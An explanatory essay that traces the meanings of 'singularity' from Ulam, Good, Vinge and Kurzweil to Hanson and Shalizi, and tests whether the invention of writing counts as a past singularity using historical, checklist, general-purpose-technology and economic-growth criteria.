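# Criteria for counting writing and other past technologies as singularities

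## What futurists mean by a singularity

Futurists use "singularity" to mean a break in history after which earlier trends or rules no longer hold. Most people who use the word mean one particular future break, which they expect machines more intelligent than people to cause. A smaller number of writers think such breaks have already happened, and some of them count the invention of writing as one. Whether they are right depends heavily on the definition, because the word has gained several meanings over about seventy years, and an event can fit one meaning but not another.

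Writers still use the term loosely. In November 2026, the journalist Carl Franzen asked in VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* whether the Singularity had arrived. Over the ten days he was discussing, AI systems had helped to produce, among other things, a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. He answered that humanity is not yet in a "post-human Singularity", since human researchers still set the agenda, but that it has clearly crossed "the threshold". Readers can't check either claim without knowing which singularity and which threshold he means.

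### Where the word comes from

Futurists took the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics. In mathematics, it means a point where a function stops behaving regularly. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and has no value at zero. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where the calculated density is infinite and the known laws of physics fail.

The earliest well-known use of "singularity" for human history comes from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his friend and fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. He wrote that these made humanity seem to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

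Later writers often quote this sentence as von Neumann's, but it is Ulam's summary of a conversation, and either man may have chosen the word "singularity". The sentence does not mention intelligent machines. It directly follows a worry of von Neumann's that humanity might one day stop valuing abstract science. The word's mathematical connotation is probably deliberate. On the next page, Ulam describes how von Neumann's knowledge of ancient history shaped his political forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where its values are known, and it cannot pass through a singularity. On this reading, the singularity is the point where forecasting from the past stops working.

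The idea of a runaway in machine intelligence developed separately. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, reports that Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities, and that the statistician I. J. Good described a self-feeding growth of intelligence in 1959. The most commonly cited version is in Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided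 that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to runaway technological progress. In a January 1983 column for the magazine *Omni* (quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, entry *Singularity*), he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. He likened the change in history that would follow to the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole, because no one could see into it beforehand. He developed the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a symposium sponsored by NASA. There he wrote that humanity was on the edge of a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth, because technology was about to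 create entities with greater than human intelligence. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge's comparison with the rise of humanity rests on how quickly minds can solve problems. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection can work, because each variation has to be tried in the world itself. People can run a "what if" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations much faster still would differ from present-day people in the same way that people differ from animals. Vinge therefore found von Neumann's version of the singularity inadequate, because he thought it referred to ordinary progress. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," he wrote. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb.

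Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could arise in four ways: computers that "wake up", computer networks that do so together with their users, computer interfaces so close that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. His subject therefore includes better tools for human minds, which he called intelligence amplification.

In the slides for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) listed the printing press, agriculture and fire as possible comparisons for the singularity, and named the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom as perhaps the closest. He also described a singularity as a place where the rules profoundly change, and added that nothing in it has to become infinite.

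Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who has done most to popularise the term, shifted the emphasis from minds to the speed of change. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". As evidence, he estimated that the rate at which people replace one fundamental technical approach with another doubles every decade. Measured at the pace of the year 2000, the twentieth century then amounts to about twenty years of progress, and the twenty-first to about twenty thousand.

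This definition is hard to apply to the past for two reasons. First, the word "future" excludes past events by stipulation, so a fair test has to drop that word and keep the rest. Second, Kurzweil expects growth to stay finite, with no mathematical discontinuity, but to become so steep that it looks like a rupture to people with unenhanced minds. An exponential curve has no special point at which it turns steep, and the bend that he calls the "knee" moves along the curve when someone redraws the graph on a different scale. A writer who calls some past date a singularity in this sense therefore has to say what made that date stand out from the dates around it.

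In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil uses the word for a more definite event, the merging of people with AI around 2045 through layers of artificial neurons that extend the brain. He calls the term a metaphor for our inability to comprehend such a radical shift with our present intelligence, and he expects people to improve their minds quickly enough to adapt.

Some growth models contain a true singularity, where a quantity becomes infinite at a definite date. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), the philosopher and futurist Anders Sandberg discusses a model in which knowledge X grows at the rate gX^φ, where g is a constant and the exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential and X is finite at every date, but if φ is greater than 1, X reaches infinity at a definite date. With φ = 2, for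 example, a starting stock X₀ grows as X₀/(1 − gX₀t), which has the shape of 1/x and becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(gX₀). Critics sometimes object that nothing physical can grow to infinity, and Sandberg found few people, if any, who think infinite progress plausible. He reads an infinity in a model as a sign that factors outside the model will take over and change the regime before the critical date. A past event can therefore qualify as a singularity without having made anything infinite.

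### Three schools

By the mid-2000s, popular discussion had mixed these ideas together. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, separated them into three schools of thought in a short post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007). He gave each school a fairly modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

The core claim of Kurzweil's school, *accelerating change*, is that technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up. On this view, people will see more change than they intuitively expect, because they expect only as much as they have already lived through. The strong claim adds that the change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a given technology will arrive.

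*The event horizon*, which Vinge advocates, is named after the boundary around a black hole from behind which no light escapes. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and that technology will soon improve on those brains, making the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable. The argument is that you would have to play chess as well as a chess computer to know where it will move, and be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. In his 2005 slides, Vinge put it more mildly, writing that what comes after a singularity is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before".

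Good proposed the idea of an *intelligence explosion*, and Yudkowsky counts himself among its advocates. The core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so if technology can significantly improve intelligence, the improved minds can improve minds further, creating a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop runs away, like a chain of nuclear fissions, and produces minds vastly more powerful than human ones before it meets physical limits.

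A runaway requires each improvement to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. This average is the feedback factor, k. If k is 0.5, one improvement leads to half an improvement, then a quarter, and so on, and the total approaches two. If k stays at 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains about 117 improvements. Showing that a technology helped people invent more things does not establish whether k was above 1.

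Yudkowsky's main point is that the three core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. This forecast contradicts the strong event horizon, which rules out predicting what such minds will do. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion, in which progress would depart from the old curve as soon as faster minds took over the work. These two strong claims are also in tension with each other, although he does not spell this out, because saying that intelligence will climb rapidly to its physical limits predicts something about a future that is supposed to be unpredictable.

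For past events, this means that evidence for a singularity in one school's sense does not necessarily support one in another's. Evidence that a technology sped up later invention would count towards accelerating change, but it would not show whether earlier people could have understood the outcome. Labelling an event a singularity is not enough either. Yudkowsky complained that nothing follows from an older definition, on which the singularity is the moment when technology develops fastest, because it picks out a date but gives no reason to care about it.

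He also made the common error of crediting Vinge with coining the word. Vinge quotes Ulam's sentence, so at most Vinge gave the term its present association with superhuman intelligence.

### What each definition requires

In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson defined a singularity as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends". He looks for such departures in the growth rate of the economy, and his definition doesn't refer to minds.

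Sandberg counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature. The major groups are accelerating change, the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion. Another meaning, the "phase transition", is especially relevant to the study of the past. It is a shift to a new form of organisation, as when single cells became parts of multicellular bodies, and its definition requires neither superhuman minds nor a particular speed.

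| Definition | Associated with | What a past event would have to have done |
|---|---|---|
| End of familiar human affairs | Ulam, reporting von Neumann | Made it impossible for life to go on as people had known it |
| Accelerating change | Kurzweil | Raised the pace of technological change so far that it transformed human life irreversibly |
| Event horizon | Vinge | Created greater-than-human intelligence, and with it a world that people before the event could not have foreseen or understood |
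| Intelligence explosion | Good, Yudkowsky | Started a loop in which each gain in intelligence caused, on average, more than one further gain of similar size |
| Economic break | Hanson | Moved the economy off its earlier growth trend and onto a much faster one |
| Phase transition | Sandberg's survey | Joined people into a new kind of organisation |

Futurists agree less on how quickly the break must happen. Vinge expected his singularity to unfold faster than any technical revolution so far, because runaway growth in intelligence would drive it. Sandberg notes that other versions range from computer timescales to historical ones, and that writers also disagree over whether the important feature is a point-like event, its uniqueness, or the long trend behind it. If a singularity must be unique, history can contain at most one. If it must be fast, record-keeping technologies are harder to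 count as singularities, because they developed over a very long time.

### External memory and its dates

External memory is any lasting record outside the brain that people can consult, such as a tally, a tablet, a book or a computer file. Writing is only one form of external memory and appeared late in its history. Kurzweil groups all these records together, "from papyrus to hard drives", and credits them with augmenting the brain's ability to perceive, recall and evaluate patterns of information. He places them in the fourth of his six epochs, that of technology, and the merger with AI in the fifth.

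The oldest candidates are notched bones. Some from southern Africa are more than 40,000 years old, and the Ishango bone, from what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, has groups of notches from roughly 20,000 years ago. Archaeologists disagree about whether the makers were counting. There is firmer evidence of counting in the small clay tokens that farming communities in the Near East used from about 8000 BCE. Their shapes seem to have stood for goods such as grain or animals. By about 3500 BCE accountants were sealing tokens inside hollow clay balls, sometimes after pressing them into the surface to show what was inside. The archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat argued that these impressions developed into writing, though her account explains the number signs better than it explains most of the others.

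Proto-cuneiform appeared at Uruk, in southern Iraq, around 3300 BCE. Officials drew or pressed signs into wet clay to record quantities, commodities and the people responsible for them. This was proto-writing, which can record things and amounts but not spoken sentences. By about 2600 BCE, some seven centuries later, scribes in Mesopotamia were writing connected texts that followed the grammar of a language. A date for "the invention of writing" could therefore refer to either of two quite different achievements.

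Writing also began more than once. Egyptian signs date back to about 3200 BCE, close enough to Uruk in time and place that scholars still argue over whether the idea spread between them. The clearest case of independent invention in the Old World is China, where the script was already mature on oracle bones from about 1250 BCE. Mesoamericans developed writing during the first millennium BCE, without contact with the Old World.

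Speakers of a Semitic language in Egypt or Sinai invented the alphabet in about 1800 BCE. They borrowed the shapes of Egyptian signs and used each for a single consonant, which cut the number of signs a learner needed from hundreds to fewer than thirty. Greeks added letters for vowels in about 800 BCE.

Printing changed how records were copied but did not change the script. Printers in East Asia were using carved wooden blocks by the eighth century CE, Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay in China in the 1040s, and Korean printers had metal type by 1377. Johannes Gutenberg was running a press in Mainz by about 1450 and had finished printing about 180 copies of his Bible by 1455.

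## What the claim about writing asserts

People who have called writing a singularity have mostly done so in passing. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, wrote in his 2006 blog essay *The Singularity Is Always Near* that "Language is a singularity of sorts, as was writing." "Of sorts" is an important qualification, because Kelly was arguing against the idea of a technological singularity. He thinks that exponential charts appear to show a singularity wherever they end, and that people living through a real shift cannot see it. He adds that the path to both language and writing was continuous. In his view, "the rules of the game" change as a new level of organisation forms on top of the old one. This is close to the "phase transition" in Sandberg's survey and far from Vinge's view.

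The economic historian Brad DeLong hedged less in *Today's economic history* (2015), writing that the language, agriculture and writing Singularities, "and perhaps now a fourth", have changed human life "beyond all recognition". He was discussing a passage in the *Iliad* and arguing that people usually call something natural because they grew up with it. He did not explain how he chose the three. The list is also hard to reconcile with *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, a 2013 post that he later republished with an introduction, in which he calls the years from 1776 to 1914 "the real singularity in human history". Perhaps industrialisation is the fourth Singularity on the 2015 list, but "now" would be an odd word for a period that ended in 1914.

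Larry Kummer, who edits the website Fabius Maximus, gives a reason for each past singularity he lists in *Looking at technological singularities in our past & future* (2015). He says fire gave people power over their environment, agriculture greatly expanded their food supply, and writing was "the key to accumulating knowledge over generations". By 2019, in *Prepare for the next singularity. It will change everything*, he had added the industrial revolution. He uses the term "singularity" broadly, and in the 2015 post he also applies it, "in a limited sense", to the end of the international order that followed the Second World War, because nobody can see what comes after it.

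### Four claims that people run together

The claim that writing *was* a singularity means that its arrival was itself a break. Evidence for the claim has to come from the time when people began to write and show that earlier trends or rules stopped holding.

A different claim is that writing was a *step towards* a singularity, meaning that it helped to cause a later break. Kelly's other essay on the subject, *Major Transitions in Technology*, fits this reading better than his remark about singularities does. He borrowed the approach from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who divided the history of life into a few major transitions. Kelly lists six for technology: language, writing together with mathematical notation, printing, science, industrial production, and the universal communication that he saw beginning with cheap chips in everyday objects. Each one reorganises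 information at a level that did not exist before. Writing let people remember ideas more accurately, examine their structure, and index and retrieve them, which sped up trade, law and the making of calendars. Printing then spread literacy, scientists found ways to test the growing mass of claims, and manufacturers applied scientific method to their crafts.

The test for a claim of this kind is whether the later break could have happened without writing. Writing passes easily, since it is hard to imagine engineers building a railway network without drawings, contracts or timetables, but farming and fire pass just as easily. A necessary condition can also exist for a very long time without triggering anything, and well over four thousand years separate the first Mesopotamian texts from the steam engine.

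A *precursor*, by contrast, is an earlier, less noticeable change that tends to come before a break and might warn people of the next one. In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, J. Storrs Hall proposes that writing and proto-writing were the informational precursor to agriculture. Only proto-writing could have come first, because people were farming thousands of years before anyone wrote a sentence.

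Finally, writing may be only a useful comparison. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Did Human Civilization Get Off the Ground?* calls formal writing systems "the original Large Language Model", a description one can accept without believing that there was a singularity then or that there is one now.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) classes large AI models with writing and print as cultural technologies, because all of these let people use information that others have created. It also classes the models with markets and bureaucracies, which condense information as well as passing it on. A market price, for example, compresses a great deal of knowledge about production into one number that a buyer can act on without having that knowledge.

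Farrell and colleagues separate the kind of technology from the size of its effects. Steam power had large cultural effects without being a cultural technology, while Wikipedia is a new cultural technology whose effects may be limited. In 2025, they did not know whether the consequences of large models would match those of print. A person can therefore fully accept the comparison between AI and writing and still have no view on whether either is a singularity. A person can also accept the comparison but reject their other main argument, that large models are not intelligent agents, since a system that acts on its own can still give people access to what others have written.

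### What a claimant has to fix

The bare claim that "writing was a singularity" is too broad to refute. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey's *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, part of a different debate in economics, illustrates this problem with an example from the philosopher Karl Popper. Finding an angel would prove that angels exist, but no failed search could prove that they don't, because the searcher may have looked in the wrong place. However, anyone can refute the claim that a visible angel is in this room by looking. The paper concludes that a claim of existence must be closely confined before evidence can count against it. The claim about writing needs to be confined in at least four respects.

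Anyone who claims that writing was a singularity has to say what they mean by "writing". It could mean, among other things, record-keeping, full writing, the alphabet or mass literacy. Most of the world reached mass literacy only in the twentieth century, some ten thousand years after the first clay tokens. The reason given for the claim often shows which meaning it requires. Kummer cites the accumulation of knowledge over generations, which requires full writing because a tally cannot preserve an argument. Kelly cites indexing and retrieval, which require books and libraries, and those came later still.

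Place matters because people invented writing more than once. If writing alone causes a break, a similar break should have followed in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica. If it followed in only one of them, some other factor contributed. Anyone whose claim covers only Mesopotamia should say so and be ready to explain why the other cases don't count.

The choice of period can settle in advance whether writing counts as a singularity. Nearly everything about human life has changed over five thousand years, so a claimant who uses that period can point to an enormous transformation without having to show that writing caused it. A claimant who looks only at the first fifty years after the earliest tablets at Uruk will probably find little except better bookkeeping.

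The comparison is the hardest thing to settle. A historian could compare a society with itself before writing, or with a neighbour that had none, and has to consider what else was new at the time. Lipsey (2007), in *Technological Transformation, IPRs and Second Best Theory*, shows how much this can matter. He credits bronze with a great transformation in Mesopotamia in the early third millennium BCE. Large forces with bronze spears and interlocking bronze shields could surround and destroy a smaller force with few losses, which made it possible to build empires of many cities. Over a couple of centuries, kings replaced priests as rulers. The priests' command economy did not work for an extended empire, and it gave way to one with a much larger role for markets.

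A defender of writing would want to credit it with several of those changes, which happened in the same region within a few centuries of the first tablets. Lipsey may have given bronze too much credit, but anyone who credits writing instead has to explain why bronze wasn't the cause. The changes may also have led to writing. The archaeologist and historian Robin Derricourt chose writing as one of five innovations that changed human history, but his *What innovations changed the human world for ever?* (2025) leaves open how far early cities prompted writing and how far writing changed the cities.

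One version historians could test is that, between 2600 and 2000 BCE, rulers in southern Mesopotamia who used full writing governed more people, over longer distances, than either their predecessors with proto-writing or rulers elsewhere with similar farming and weapons but no script. The main merit of this version is that it could turn out to be false, but it is a far smaller claim than DeLong's. Anyone using it to argue that writing was a singularity would also have to specify how large the difference must be.

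### Changed beyond recognition

The first and loosest criterion, which comes from DeLong's phrase, is that an event was a singularity if it changed human life beyond recognition. Most people who use the word casually seem to mean something like this. The criterion rules out inventions that only made an existing activity a bit cheaper, but it doesn't specify who must find life unrecognisable or how long the change may take.

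Kummer quotes an earlier piece by DeLong that applies the criterion almost literally. DeLong had asked his twelve-year-old daughter to describe her day in a letter to ancestors who lived before farming. She gave up after a paragraph, saying that the Singularity was in the past and nobody could write such a letter. Her paragraph mentioned an iPod, a minivan and a film about people who go to weddings uninvited. DeLong thought the ancestors would understand the friendship and the parental control, but hardly any of the rest. The exercise works well as a test of all the changes since farming began, but it can't isolate the effect of writing, since an iPod depends at least as much on electricity and mass production.

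Derricourt suggests a cleaner thought experiment, which is to imagine the world with one innovation removed. This isolates writing, but it shows how much people depend on writing now, after building on it for five thousand years. It cannot show how sharply life changed for the people of Uruk, who had not yet built anything on it.

The criterion becomes much stricter with a time limit. In a reply to a reader of his 2019 post, Kummer gives the example of Bat Masterson, who was born in 1853 on a farm with dirt floors, lived as a gunfighter and lawman, and died in 1921 as a sportswriter in a New York of telephones, cars and electric power. By contrast, he thinks a housewife from a 1957 television comedy could adapt to a 2017 home without much trouble. The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson argues similarly in *The Singularity* that his mother's generation was born into a world of firelight and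 horses and died in one where no two cities were more than a long day's journey apart. He concludes that the Singularity has already happened and "we missed it".

If a break has to fit within one lifetime, there is a good case for counting the industrial revolution and its aftermath but almost none for counting writing. Connected texts appeared seven centuries, or nearly thirty generations, after proto-cuneiform. DeLong says that before 1800 the economy worked much the same at the end of any given century as at the beginning. A standard requiring substantial economic change within a century would therefore exclude agriculture and writing, two of the three singularities on his own 2015 list.

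### Shalizi's checklist

The statistician Cosma Shalizi is more specific. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), he counts only the industrial revolution, which he also calls the long nineteenth century, as the Singularity, and says that it was over by the end of 1918. He lists six things that people expect of the Singularity and says that the industrial revolution met each one. He calls the idea a "semi-crank pet notion", and he is partly being playful in describing Victorian history in the language of science fiction, but his list can still be applied to other events.

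The first condition is *exponential but unpredictable growth of technology*, which requires that long-term forecasting has become impossible, even for geniuses. Nobody has figures for the growth of technology in the fourth millennium BCE, but the known dates suggest a slow process, with more than four thousand years between the first tokens and the first tablets. Unpredictability is easier to grant, since an official recording barley at Uruk could not have foreseen the *Iliad*. But people at most dates in history could not have foreseen the next two thousand years, so unpredictability does little to set writing apart.

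Next, Shalizi asks for a *massive, disorienting transformation* that reaches ecology, mentality and social organisation. Farmers had already transformed the ecology of the Near East before anyone wrote. Psychologists and anthropologists dispute whether literacy changes mentality. The case for social organisation is better, although cities also contributed to that change, as did bronze if Lipsey is right. The change was spread over thirty generations, so it may not have disoriented anybody.

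Of the criteria, writing best meets the *annihilation of the constraints of space and time*. The passage that DeLong took from the *Iliad* illustrates this. King Proetus wants the hero Bellerophon dead but is unwilling to kill him himself, so he scratches "deadly signs" on a folded tablet and has Bellerophon carry it overseas to another king, who is to arrange the death. The message travels without its author, carried by a man who does not know what it is. Other texts have outlived their authors by thousands of years. But the tablet moved no faster than Bellerophon, and letters on land could go only about as fast as a horse until railways and the telegraph removed that limit in the nineteenth century. "Annihilation" therefore overstates what writing did to distance, though perhaps not what it did to time.

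On a plain reading, writing fails the fourth condition, the *fusion of humanity and machines*, because a clay tablet is not a machine. Someone who claims that writing was a singularity could appeal to the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argue that things outside the head can be part of a person's mind. The Foundation for American Innovation applies their idea to writing. But a notched bone can also extend its owner's memory, so by this argument the fusion began tens of thousands of years before writing.

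Shalizi's fifth item is the creation of *vast, inhuman systems of information-processing, communication and control*, by which he means self-regulating markets and modern bureaucracies. The early history of writing lends some support to the claim here, because officials at Uruk developed proto-cuneiform for administration. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Shalizi call bureaucracy a "crucial, ancient social technology", but they stress that modern versions are much larger, coordinating millions or even billions of people who will never meet. The administrators of a Sumerian city had the beginnings of such a system, though whether that is enough depends on how literally one takes "vast".

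The last condition is that these systems have an *implacable drive to expand* and pull more and more of the world into themselves. Written administration spread in the very long run but was fragile for much of its history. The Mycenaean Greeks kept palace accounts in the Linear B script. After their palaces collapsed around 1200 BCE, writing disappeared from Greece for about four centuries, until Greeks borrowed the alphabet. Markets and bureaucracies had no comparable setback in the nineteenth century.

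Writing therefore fits the criterion on space and time fairly well and the one on bureaucracy partly, but it does poorly on speed and machines. It would be a mistake to treat this result as a score, because Shalizi sets no pass mark and chose the criteria with the industrial revolution in view, which helps explain why it fits them best. His dates have also changed. In 2010 he wrote that the Singularity was over by 1918, but in their 2026 essay Farrell and Shalizi say that it began two centuries ago and treat AI as a further stage of a "Long Industrial Revolution" that is still going on.

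### How the count varies

Without an agreed threshold, the number of past breaks can vary widely. At the low end, the engineer Masoud Makrehchi (2025) argues in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that no past transition was a strict singularity, because people eventually brought each disruption under control through new norms and institutions. Hardly any past case could meet this standard, because a society that came through a disruption well enough to write its history had probably learned to govern it to some extent. At the high end, Lipsey lists about two dozen technologies that transformed societies over the last ten thousand years, though he does not call them singularities. Derricourt does not use the word for his five innovations either.

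| Author | Past breaks or transformations | Count | Writing on the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makrehchi | None | 0 | No |
| Shalizi (2010) | Industrial revolution | 1 | No |
| DeLong (2013) | The years 1776 to 1914 | 1 | No |
| Bisson | Electricity, fast travel and the other changes of his mother's lifetime | 1 | No |
| Kelly (2006) | Language, writing | 2 | Yes |
| Kummer (2015) | Fire, agriculture, writing | 3 | Yes |
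| DeLong (2015) | Language, agriculture, writing, perhaps a fourth | 3 or 4 | Yes |
| Kummer (2019) | Fire, agriculture, writing, industrial revolution | 4 | Yes |
| Derricourt | Fire, the horse, writing, printing, radio | 5 | Yes |
| Kelly, on major transitions | Language, writing and mathematical notation, printing, science, industrial production, universal communication | 6 | Yes |
| Lipsey | Technologies from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology | About 25 | Yes |

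Every list of great changes here with more than one entry includes writing, except Hanson's, which counts changes in the economy's growth rate. Writers who pick out only one break all choose something else.

Some of the variation comes from how the authors draw boundaries. Lipsey counts the domestication of plants and of animals separately, while DeLong and Kummer count one agricultural revolution. Lipsey also starts about ten thousand years ago, which leaves out fire and language. Kelly omits iron, steam and electricity because he is interested only in the organisation of information. The authors are not answering the same question, so counting how many mention writing would tell a reader very little.

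### General-purpose technologies

Writing may fit better into an economic category, the general-purpose technology. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, proposed that a few such technologies drive whole eras of growth, and gave the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors as likely examples. In their sense, a general-purpose technology has three features: many sectors use it, it has a lot of room for technical improvement, and as it improves, research in the sectors that use it becomes more productive. They call this last effect innovational complementarity.

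Bekar and colleagues expand this to six characteristics:

1. The technology develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies.
2. It makes possible many later inventions that are not part of it.
3. Some of those transform the economy, and often politics and society too.
4. It has no close substitutes.
5. People use it widely, across much or all of the economy.
6. It starts out crude and becomes more complex.

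They apply the list to electricity and to the three-masted sailing ship. Most of it is also straightforward to apply to writing. Writing grew up with clay tablets, seals, papyrus, ink and schools for scribes. It made law codes, libraries and written mathematics possible. Derricourt mentions its administrative, military, religious, propagandist and personal uses. Proto-cuneiform was crude compared with what followed.

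The condition about substitutes is difficult to apply to writing. An accountant in 3300 BCE could have kept using tokens, and a king could have sent a messenger with a good memory. But nothing could really replace writing for a long technical text, or for an archive that strangers would consult a century later. Writing may therefore have met this condition only gradually, as people found uses for it that nothing else could serve. Bekar and colleagues expect this kind of gradual change. They say the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, and that people can argue about when it became one.

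Lipsey lists writing at 3400–3200 BCE and printing in the sixteenth century CE. He says his dates show when each technology came into common use in the West. This can't be quite right for writing, because his date marks the start of proto-writing, when it was still a tool for specialists.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr questioned the category's boundaries in his 2006 review of *Economic Transformations*, the book in which Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar set out their theory. He pointed out that electric power goes into the production of many other goods, whereas a printing press has only one kind of output, even if people use it for many purposes. He also wondered why the book included ships but not the screw, which is part of almost every mechanical device. Bekar and colleagues answer the objection about single outputs with a broader definition, under which a technology with one generic use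 qualifies if most of the economy relies on it. The objection arguably applies less to writing than to printing, because accounts, contracts and plans are inputs to other work.

"General-purpose technology" describes writing more precisely than "singularity" does, and it is easier to defend because it claims less. Bekar and colleagues deliberately leave economic growth out of the definition so that they can examine a technology's effects separately. They argue that the laser meets all six conditions yet caused no upheaval, because it fitted into the existing economy. They add that a general-purpose technology rarely has a definite date of arrival. A technology can therefore qualify without any break in history. Some economists do reserve the label for two or three technologies since the industrial revolution, which they see, in a description Bekar and colleagues quote, as "singularities or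 extreme cases of radical innovations". Anyone who applies the label to writing in that narrower sense needs separate evidence of a break.

### The case for the loose use

Even so, there is one good reason to keep using the word for past events. People who talk about a coming singularity often assume that nothing like it has ever happened, and a loose remark about writing or steam engines makes them check. Shalizi ends his post by asking why science fiction keeps placing "a pale mirage" of the Singularity in the future when the real thing is so visible in the past. Derricourt calls the wider habit "presentism", the sense that one's own society stands at the top of some historical trajectory.

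The correction also has practical value. If earlier generations went through upheavals on this scale, there is a record of what they did about them. A reader who believes the future break has no precedent has no reason to study that record. Farrell and colleagues point to editors, peer review and libel law, which tempered the effects of print, and to deposit insurance and securities regulators, which did the same for markets. People had to work for all of these and keep revising them.

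The argument needs only one convincing example, and the industrial revolution is a better one than writing. It happened faster, it is far better documented, and even the shortest lists of past singularities tend to include it. Adding writing doesn't strengthen the argument. The loose use of "singularity" also doesn't challenge Vinge's position. He could agree that writing and steam power changed human life beyond recognition, but reply that human minds were still in charge afterward, which is what he expects to change.

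## Did economic growth change its rate?

Hanson's economic definition of a singularity is the easiest one to test, provided that usable figures exist, because it relies on a measurable growth rate rather than a judgment about whether life changed beyond recognition. In his Foresight Institute essay, Hall measures the economy instead of minds because he thinks intelligence matters for getting things done faster and more cheaply, and that even pencil and paper make a person more intelligent. A big enough gain in intelligence, whatever its source, should therefore speed up the growth of the world economy. Hall isn't interested in local improvements that leave the world economy roughly where it was.

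### Three growth modes

Hanson divides economic history into growth modes, long eras in which the economy doubles at roughly steady intervals. For the hunting era, he uses population as a stand-in for output. In his IEEE Spectrum article, the population grows from about 10,000 protohumans to about 4 million people over two million years. This 400-fold rise amounts to between eight and nine doublings, each taking roughly a quarter of a million years. The economy doubled far more quickly in the farming and industrial eras.

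| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era | Time the switch took | Doublings in the era |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | About 250,000 years | | | 9 |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250-fold | A few millennia | 7 |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60-fold | A few centuries | 10 by 2008 |

Both switches took much less time than the economy had previously taken to double. Hanson calls them singularities because of both their speed and their size.

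The pattern implies four fairly strict conditions. First, the growth rate has to rise, not just the size of the economy. Suppose writing had made the world economy 50% larger once, and growth had then continued at the farming rate. People would have gained about 500 years of growth, but the doubling time would still have been 900 years. Second, the rise has to be large. Hanson sets no minimum, but the growth rate rose 250-fold and 60-fold in his two cases, and Hall expects the next jump to be only about fifteenfold. Third, the change has to finish within one doubling time of the old era, which for farmers means about 900 years. Fourth, the new rate has to last, because a population recovering from a plague can also grow fast for a century.

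The seven centuries between proto-cuneiform and connected texts fit within the time limit, but the limit applies to changes in the growth rate, and Hanson doesn't think writing changed that rate. He says the innovations behind the two switches were "far more potent" than fire, writing, computers or plastics. He judges potency by the effect on growth, so this doesn't mean that writing was unimportant. *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (Hanson, 2022) lists sex, language, writing and electronic computing as things that look as if they should have changed the growth rate but did not seem to do so at the time. Hanson thinks they were probably important enabling factors that were not sufficient on their own.

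He uses diminishing returns to explain why most inventions don't change the growth rate. Even a spectacular improvement to one of a tractor's thousands of parts makes the tractor only slightly better. The world economy has more interacting parts than anything else people have made, so a single invention usually has no noticeable effect on overall growth. For example, growth was fairly steady between 1950 and 2003, even as computers spread through most of the economy.

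Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, asked what a single technology would have to do to overcome this. It would need to raise the return on the worst project that anyone still invests in, which means improving almost every kind of capital. Otherwise, whatever improves least becomes a bottleneck. He concluded that no technology so far appeared to have met these conditions. Writing would fall short because it left many kinds of capital largely unimproved. A Sumerian estate with good accounts wasted less grain and lost track of fewer workers, but it still needed land, water and labour to grow barley.

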